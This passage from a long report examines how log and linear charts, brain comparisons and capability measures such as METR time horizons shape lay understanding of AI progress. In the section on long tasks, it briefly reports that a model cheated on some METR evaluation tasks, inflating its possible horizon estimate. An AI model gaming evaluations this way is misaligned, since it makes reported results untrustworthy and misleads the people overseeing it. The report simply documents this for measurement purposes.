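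A similar experiment supported their result. Ryan and Evers (2021) gave people linear or logarithmic charts of cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland and asked them to predict future cases. Their earlier abstract, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that logarithmic charts led to less accurate predictions and made Covid-19 seem less dangerous. Education reduced the effects but did not remove them.

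Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) got different results in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. They surveyed 2,500 Canadians, who saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about staying at home and when people would return to work. This doesn't contradict the findings on comprehension, because they asked only about attitudes. More than half of respondents already gave confinement the highest possible support, which left little for a chart to change.

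*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) conflicts more directly with the results of Romano and colleagues. Hutzler's team explained linear and logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated much less with logarithmic charts, at least for the slower outbreaks, and came close to the right answer when cases grew by about 31 per cent a day. With faster growth, the worst forecasts came from linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000 instead of 1,000, because the taller axis flattened the early part of the curve. A linear chart of computing power would need a very tall axis to include a line for the human brain.

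Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found a likely reason for the disagreement. They gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of imaginary cases in three countries, on one scale or the other, and asked everyone the same questions, some about what the chart showed and others about what would happen next.

| Task | Right with a linear chart | Right with a logarithmic chart |
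|---|---|---|
| Read a value off the curve | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The students read current values better on a linear chart, but they judged future growth better on a logarithmic one. When they had to forecast an exact number, they guessed too low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one. Computer science students did no better than language students, although they felt more confident.

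On the logarithmic chart, many students read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300. The same mistake on a brain chart would produce a far larger error. A dot halfway between 10^13 and 10^17 stands for 10^15, but a reader who thinks in equal steps would take it for about 5 × 10^16, so a machine with one hundredth of the higher figure would seem to have half of it.

A logarithmic axis spaces thousand, million and billion equally, so it may also reinforce the habit of treating them as equal steps. In Perceptual Edge's *Linear Versus Logarithmic Thinking about Numbers*, Stephen Few argues that this habit comes from these labels, not from a natural feeling for logarithms, and that people need training to think in logarithms.

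The linear version has the opposite fault. Suppose a chart ten centimetres tall has Kurzweil's 10^16 line at the top and the curve reaches it in 2036. At the end of 2025 the curve would be less than two millimetres above the bottom, and the whole twentieth century would lie flat along the axis. The curve would reach half the height of the chart only 1.7 years before it reached the line. Somebody looking at this chart in 2025 would probably think the line was out of reach, while on the logarithmic chart the same machines would look close to it.

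A linear chart of recent years is safer for showing how far today's machines are from an estimate of the brain's computing power. A logarithmic chart is better for showing whether growth is steady or speeding up, if readers know how to read it. Showing both seems sensible, but Romano and colleagues did not test this, partly because they expected people to look only at the linear one.

### Asking when instead of how much

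When a chart of computing power includes a line for the human brain, readers may ask when the curve will cross it. One of Timmers and Wagenaar's experiments comes close to testing how well people judge this. They gave 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which would reach the edge of the graph first. One curve got steeper, as exponential growth does, and the other levelled off. Both were due to reach the edge at the same moment, but students picked the one that levelled off 67 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that curve was rising or falling. This bias was large for strongly bent curves and disappeared for gently bent ones. So on an ordinary linear chart, readers probably expect a curve that keeps getting steeper to meet the line above it later than it will.

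People did much better when they worked from a description in words. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, that a country had 974 cases of a disease. The study took place in March 2020. It described the growth as either 26 per cent a day or a doubling every three days, which are nearly the same. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The right answers were about a million cases and 30 days.

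| Growth described as | Median estimate of cases after 30 days | Share who guessed too few cases | Share who guessed too long a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 21% |

The median estimate of the time was exactly right with either description. The students also estimated the time for a slower outbreak, which doubled every eight days and took 80 days to reach a million cases. Among those who saw the doubling time, the median answer was again exactly right. Knowing about exponential growth bias did not protect people from it.

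A chart with a threshold may therefore prompt the question that people answer best, which is when the threshold will be crossed. But unlike a threshold of a million cases, the human brain line is not an exact number. Readers who correctly work out the date of a crossing may trust it too much, because they can do so without learning how uncertain the line is.

### Descriptions that help

Schonger and Sele's results favour doubling times over growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts on its website, gives the growth in chip performance per dollar as 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. All three are correct, but the doubling time is probably the easiest for a general reader to use.

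Another option is to show the inverse of the growing quantity, which falls. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested describing rising prices by how many litres of petrol a dollar buys. When 35 students saw falling series of numbers, they underestimated the change much less than people had with rising series, and about a quarter extended the series correctly. The equivalent for computing is the price of a fixed amount of computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, chips that together perform 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, cost about $14,000 in early 2023 and about $5,700 at the end of 2025.

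Logarithmic charts also become easier to read with more labels and a short explanation. After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues told students with the logarithmic chart that each main label was ten times the one before, and gave them a new version with extra labels and gridlines. The share who could read a value off the curve rose from 35 to 89 per cent among computer science students, but only from 50 to 58 per cent among language students. The test can't separate the effects of the explanation, the extra labels and simply looking again. But the results suggest that a note beside a chart will help readers with some mathematics more than it helps other readers.

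A writer can also put the result in words so that readers don't have to read the axis, for example, "If prices keep falling at the current rate, $1,000 of AI chips will match one respected estimate of the brain's computing power around 2030, but other estimates put the date as early as 2019 or as late as 2042."

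## What readers conclude when a computer is compared to a brain

Someone who reads that $1,000 of AI chips may match a human brain around 2030 might take this as a claim about arithmetic alone, or might expect a cheap machine that thinks like a person. A search of two large archives of research papers found no experiment that showed lay people a comparison of computing power with the brain and measured what they concluded from it. The closest evidence comes from experiments that described AI in other ways, so it is only indirect.

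A reader who sees that a computer "equals 1,000 brains" could conclude that it is as clever as a person, that it works like one, that it is conscious, or that machines are about to surpass people. None of these conclusions implies another. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without thinking the way he did, and people can accept that it won without believing it was conscious.

### Crediting a machine with a mind

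Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how a short video changes people's view of AI. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described the jobs they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

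| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | All other groups | Conclusion it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 | As clever as a person |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 | Works like a person |
| Emotional capacities, a group that included self-awareness and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 | Conscious |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 | None of the four |

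The companion video raised the first three ratings by about half a point each. The effect on mental capacities remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five that the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what the video said. The effect also appeared in a follow-up nine months later with 604 new participants.

The machine and tool videos didn't raise the ratings of mental capacities. A brain comparison describes hardware, as the machine video did, but measures it against a brain, which has a mind. The experiment can't show whether readers would respond to the description of hardware or to the comparison with something that has a mind.

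People who watched any video were also more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7), although both groups gave the models nearly the same average ratings. A brain comparison might similarly make readers more confident without changing what they believe.

### As clever as a person

Some readers think of AI as a brain before any journalist makes the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected the metaphors that the public uses for AI. In about 10 per cent of the answers (1,187), people compared it to a brain. One person called AI "an external brain you can access to help you solve problems". A reader who uses "brain" in this way, to mean thinking and solving problems, will probably take "equals 1,000 brains" as a statement about ability, even if the writer meant only FLOP/s.

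The word "computer" can also change how people judge the same performance. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people rated an agent's confidence at 56.8 on average when researchers described it as a computer algorithm and 48.0 when they described it as another person, although its behaviour was identical. Similarly, in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), claims that AI was helping people click back and forth between two targets raised the performance they expected but not the performance they achieved. A test of brain comparisons therefore needs a group that reads about the same computer with no mention of a brain, or its result will include the effect of the word "computer".

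### Whether mentioning the brain makes an argument more convincing

People may also treat a comparison with the brain as a reason, as in "AI will soon match people, because computers now have the brain's computing power". In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues studied how people respond to irrelevant references to the brain. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. Some versions also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the logic. The irrelevant brain information made the explanations more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts. The effect was largest for bad explanations.

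Later studies have largely repeated the result for text. In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found it in experiments with 385 college students. Adding brain scan pictures to the text had no further effect, and students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible. Pictures alone seem to have little influence. Robert Michael and colleagues found little or no effect when they repeated an earlier study of brain images in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that the effect extends beyond neuroscience, and that people prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when the reference is irrelevant.

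This gives some reason to expect that the explanation "because it has the brain's computing power" will sound better than it should, since it appeals both to the brain and to a more basic process. But the original experiments were about human psychology, where the brain is relevant. They also measured how satisfying an explanation was, and a reader can find an explanation satisfying without accepting a forecast based on it.

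### Conscious

A substantial minority of people already think that some AI is sentient, meaning that it can feel or have experiences. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 3,500 Americans over three rounds. In 2023, about one in five said that some AI systems were already sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17 per cent of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults said that sentient AI existed, 45 per cent said that it didn't and 38 per cent were unsure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the survey ran again in 2025 but gives no results from that round.

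These surveys show how many readers might be open to the idea, but they don't link the belief to news about hardware. It could just as easily come from films or from talking to a chatbot. The companion video suggests that a message can push people toward this belief, but the average rating for emotional capacities stayed close to the bottom of the scale.

People also respond to being told that AI is unlike a human mind. The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested definitions of AI for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again. About 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. One of the two most effective definitions stated that AI does not have awareness or consciousness like humans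 do, and reduced people's focus on AI as a conscious being. Every participant read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

Based on this, the FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, and then to add that it differs from human intelligence. A headline that gives a machine's power as a number of human brains does almost the opposite, though the institute did not test any headlines of this kind.

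### About to surpass us

According to Pauketat and colleagues, the American public already expects human-like AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within two to five years. A brain comparison may therefore reinforce this expectation more often than it creates it. The FrameWorks Institute also reports that people commonly see AI and humankind as opponents, which adds to worries about jobs. A chart of a machine's curve climbing towards a line marked "human brain" seems likely to encourage that view, though nobody has tested whether it does.

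Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closest to testing how such language affects expectations. They had 718 Americans answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles on either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Some read versions with human-like wording, for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same material with neutral wording, which referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". One question was whether AI would be as good as human doctors within 10 to 20 years, and others concerned losing control of AI and its effect on society.

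Human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how AI would compare with teachers. About 360 people read each kind of wording, which gave the study a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

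To check that one reading session could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles warning of catastrophe. Afterward, these readers saw AI's effect on society as clearly worse and had less faith in safety testing. The drop in faith is less certain, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and this part of the study had no comparison group. Even these warnings did not make people more likely to expect AI to replace human workers.

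The results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because Hou's team changed only the wording, while the companion video made a different claim about what language models are. A brain comparison is more like the video, because "equals 1,000 brains" adds a claim to an article. That makes an effect more likely, but which of the four conclusions it would affect is still a guess.

### Dismissing real progress

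Someone whose chatbot has just made a silly mistake, and who then reads that the data centre behind it equals 2 million brains, might instead decide that all news about AI is exaggerated. They would have some reason to doubt the comparison, because supercomputers had passed the whole of Carlsmith's range by 2018 without gaining a person's abilities. But they would be wrong to dismiss test results as well, since by early 2026 AI systems were completing software tasks that take people hours.

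The follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues hints at how this might begin. Participants answered factual questions with help from Theta, an imaginary chatbot that contradicted itself in half of its responses. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't used it yet. Among people who had watched the tool video, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33. Seeing mistakes lowered people's opinion of the models, but even the lowest of these ratings was above the middle of the scale.

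Other evidence suggests that high expectations of AI are hard to lower. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), researchers told 64 people that an AI system was adjusting the pace of a task. They described the system positively to some and negatively to others, and the negative description did not remove the placebo effect. Only 27 of the 64 fully believed in the system, so this isn't strong evidence, but one implausible comparison probably won't make most readers sceptical. It is unknown whether years of such comparisons would.

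Attempts to correct exaggeration can also go too far. A reader who learns only that AI finds patterns in data has little reason to expect it to write working software. The FrameWorks Institute counts its messages as successful when they calm fears that AI will take over. That suits its aim of turning attention to present harms such as biased decisions, but it doesn't show that readers have a more accurate idea of what AI can do.

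### The missing experiment

A direct test would describe one machine in four ways and randomly assign each participant to one description. The machine should be a real system running a real AI program, with the companies involved left unnamed. Suppose it runs at 10^18 FLOP/s. All four descriptions would open with the same paragraph, which includes this speed, and each would then add a different sentence.

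| Version | Sentence that follows the speed |
|---|---|
| FLOP/s only | A neutral fact of about the same length, such as the size of the building |
| Brains | "That is equal to 1,000 human brains." |
| Brains with a range | "Estimates of the brain's computing power vary, so that is equal to between 10 and 100,000 human brains." |
| Task result | "The AI program running on it fixed 70 out of 100 software faults that each take a professional about an hour." |

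The brain figures are based on Carlsmith's best guess and the two ends of his range. The task result here is invented, but the experiment would use the program's actual score.

To measure perceived ability, the researchers would ask participants to estimate how many times out of 100 the program succeeds at each of about a dozen tasks. They would choose tasks on which they had already tested the program, including some it does well and some it does badly, and leave these tasks out of the descriptions. By comparing the estimates with the test results, they could see whether participants overestimate or underestimate the program, which they could not learn from a general question such as "How intelligent is this system?"

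The scoring should record the direction of the errors separately from their size. If the program succeeds 80 times at one task and 30 times at another, someone who guesses 95 and 10 is 15 too high and 20 too low. Those guesses are only 2.5 too low on average, but they miss by an average of 17.5. A description could therefore leave readers badly informed even if their errors average out to nearly zero.

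To measure confidence, a study could ask participants to give a low and a high figure for each task, aiming to be 80 per cent sure that the true score lies between them. Well-judged ranges would contain the true score about eight times in ten. Participants should give wider ranges when the brain comparison is presented as a range than when it is presented as a single figure. If they don't, they are ignoring the uncertainty.

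The study should test recall twice, once after some unrelated questions and again about six weeks later, because Riederer and colleagues found that comparisons still helped after that long. Participants would try to recall the machine's speed, and any answer within a factor of ten would count as right. Those who had read about brains would also say how many brains the machine was compared to, and whether scientists agree on the number.

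Participants would answer separate questions, in random order, about whether the machine works like a brain, whether it has experiences and how soon machines will outdo people at most jobs. To test whether they dismiss other AI news, they would all then read a short, accurate report of a different advance in AI and rate how much they believed it.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the calculation is:

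people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

Detecting a medium-sized difference of 0.5 requires about 84 people per group, close to the minimum of 90 that Chen and colleagues planned for. A single added sentence will probably have a smaller effect than a five-minute video, and detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 525 people per group. Comparing three versions with the FLOP/s version requires a stricter threshold to allow for chance findings, which raises the number to about 675 per group, or 2,700 in all.

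People's answers can also depend on where they were recruited. Both the video and the wording experiments used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Pauketat and colleagues ran the AIMS survey both there and on a national sample, and the answers differed significantly on 82 per cent of the items. On Prolific, 64 per cent of people had talked with an AI or robot, against 29 per cent nationally. Only 11 per cent of the Prolific participants thought that sentient AI existed. Differences in age, politics and experience of AI didn't reliably explain the gaps, so the researchers doubted that adjusting for them would make Prolific results match national ones. An experiment about newspaper readers should recruit a nationally representative sample from the start.

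The researchers should also avoid excluding people who misunderstand the description itself. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test. This removed 19 per cent of those who read the neutral articles about language models, but only 5 per cent of those who read the human-like articles about recommendation systems. A paragraph that gives only FLOP/s is likely to be the hardest of the four to understand, so a similar rule would leave that group with the best readers. Testing people on the opening paragraph instead, which everyone reads, would avoid this.

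Comparing a program to "1,000 human brains" is useful if people who read the comparison estimate the program's scores more accurately than people who read only its speed, even if the figure is rough. The comparison misleads readers if it raises their guesses on every task, including those the program fails. Reporting a task result might also mislead readers, who may assume that a program that is good at fixing software is good at everything else.

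## Describing progress in AI by what systems can do

When the AI Futures Project stopped basing its forecasts on the brain, it began using the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Measuring what a system does avoids the two weakest steps in a brain comparison, which are estimating the brain's computing power and guessing what a machine with that much of it could do. But measures of ability can also mislead, and many people have misread the best-known one.

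### How a time horizon works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a system completes in half of its attempts.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays professionals to do them against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. There were 228 tasks in the suite that METR used in early 2026. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR typically had about four human attempts at each, and used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent without usable timings. The AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

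log-odds of success = α − β × log2(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their logarithm. A more able system has a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero at even odds, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β). If a system has a four-hour horizon and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length, it would succeed on 33 per cent of eight-hour tasks, 67 per cent of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks.

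Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached about 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who built the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

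*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The long-run trend in METR's earlier data was a doubling every six or seven months, or three- to fourfold growth a year.

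Readers know how long a working week is, so a time horizon needs no perspective sentence to explain it. But because the unit is familiar, they tend to assume they know what the measure means.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

The hours in an AI system's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. The most common mistake is to read a two-hour horizon as meaning that the system can work unattended for two hours, a reading METR rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task might take a system half an hour.

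GPT-5 had a 50 per cent success rate at a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its reliability varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, asking it to try again may therefore not help much.

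The measure also covers a narrow range of work. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors reported that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might finish much sooner. A company also can't automate all its jobs below the horizon, because some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

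Journalists have made some of these mistakes and corrected others. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling is in the length of tasks AI can complete. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, the way temperature has degrees Celsius, so "twice as good" has no definite meaning. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, wrote that a measure which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". The first myth on Thompson's list is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

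Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while outside that range longer tasks were harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's logarithmic chart.

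### When the tasks run out

A test can't measure the full ability of a system that passes nearly all of it, and METR has struggled to write long tasks as fast as AI systems learn to complete them. *How to game the METR plot* found that METR's chart relied on 14 one- to four-hour tasks for the top models of 2025. The later suite was larger, but only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

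METR's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In a March note, METR (2026) said the choice of tasks was the most important source of this uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

Cheating can affect the estimate even more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

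The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Reasonable changes moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error about as large as the difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every system's horizon is too long by that factor but the ratio between two systems stays the same, just as the brain estimate cancels out when someone compares two machines. The trend itself would be wrong, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take most people.

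### Tasks that a program can't mark

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The November update therefore included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

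OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar gap within the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A 46 per cent success rate on tasks of that length implies a horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

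Naam's comparison is a strong argument against using METR's trend to forecast office work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR had already reported that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its benchmark index.

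METR has also begun to measure how much AI helps the people who use it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for adjusting AI models, and randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or a later Anthropic model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast. The result comes from a pilot study of one task. But the comparison in hours is hard to misread, because it refers to time people actually spent working.

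### Forecasting contests

Forecasting questions have an advantage over most tests because a model can't have memorised answers that nobody knows yet. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

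Few readers could say whether 20 points is a lot. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so for a yes-or-no question the gap is:

gap = 100 × ln(professionals' probability ÷ bots' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 20 points means that the professionals gave it about 61 per cent, and a gap of 0.26 points means that they gave it 50.1 per cent.

A headline such as "AI now predicts the future as well as experts" would still go too far. The contest used questions that Metaculus could settle within months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for the next decade. The result also applies to a team of ten bots, and a single bot that a reader might use could do worse. A tie means only that the contest did not detect a difference between the two teams.

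### One test, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

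The setup is the software that connects a model to a test, for example by giving it tools and managing its turns. A model may fail a puzzle it has the ability to solve because the setup is poor, while a setup adapted to the test may account for part of a model's score. Scores from standard and adapted setups are both correct, but the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapted one comes closer to showing the most that a model can do.

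*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier model, reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who compared this with the 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra would wrongly conclude that the newer model was much worse, because the two scores are not comparable.

A score near 100 per cent also leaves little room to show later progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, so a model twice as good at mathematics could gain at most two points. The rise from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent in eight months is real, but its size partly reflects how difficult the puzzles happened to be.

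Combining many tests into one index delays this problem but hides how much a model's ability varies between tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch AI's overall index, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A reader who used the overall index to choose a model for writing code would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

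### Reporting computing power beside a result

Computing power still belongs in an article about AI, as long as the writer presents it as an input to a system. When giving a machine's speed, the writer should state the numerical precision of the calculations and whether the figure is a peak rating or a test result. A figure from an earlier year, or a doubling time, shows the trend.

Writers can give the ability result beside the computing figure, with the date and conditions of the test. For example, they could write, "The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 3.6-fold each year since 2020. Over roughly the same period, the length of software task that the best AI systems complete in half of attempts doubled about every six or seven months."

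Task horizons and training compute have grown at similar rates, since a doubling every six or seven months is a three- to fourfold increase each year. Readers could easily conclude that ability rises in proportion to computing power, even though algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would also grow much faster than training compute did. Writers should report both increases without using one to explain the other.

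For a model in use, the relevant input is the computing or time it spends on each task, which companies sometimes publish. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model did better in about half the time, which the scores alone would not show.

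### Wording a comparison with the brain

A writer who has to mention the brain needs to decide which sense of "equal" is meant, which estimate the figure comes from and how wide the range is. Most articles will use Carlsmith's sense, which is enough computing power to do the brain's tasks if the right software existed. That definition rules out the verbs "equals", "matches" and "thinks like". The estimate needs a name and a date, because two recent papers' figures give brain counts for the same machine that differ by a factor of ten.

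A sentence that meets all three conditions could read: "By a 2020 estimate, a computer with the right software would need about 10^15 FLOP/s to do what a human brain does, though the figure could plausibly be a hundred times lower or higher." It describes only the brain and leaves the machine for another sentence, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about what the machine can do.

### Whether a range costs trust

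*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports that people noticed when a number was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The paper covers five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts on subjects such as unemployment and global warming, some with no mention of uncertainty, some with a numerical range and some with a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower.

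"Between 10 and 100,000 brains" is probably better than "about 1,000 brains, though estimates vary". The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments behind it used ranges far narrower than the 10,000-fold range for the brain.

The reason for the uncertainty may also affect how readers respond. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined earlier experiments and found that ranges and probabilities tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports that scientists disagreed tended to have negative ones. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary partly because experts disagree, so a writer could truthfully present them as a range or as a dispute. Presenting them as a range would probably reduce trust less.

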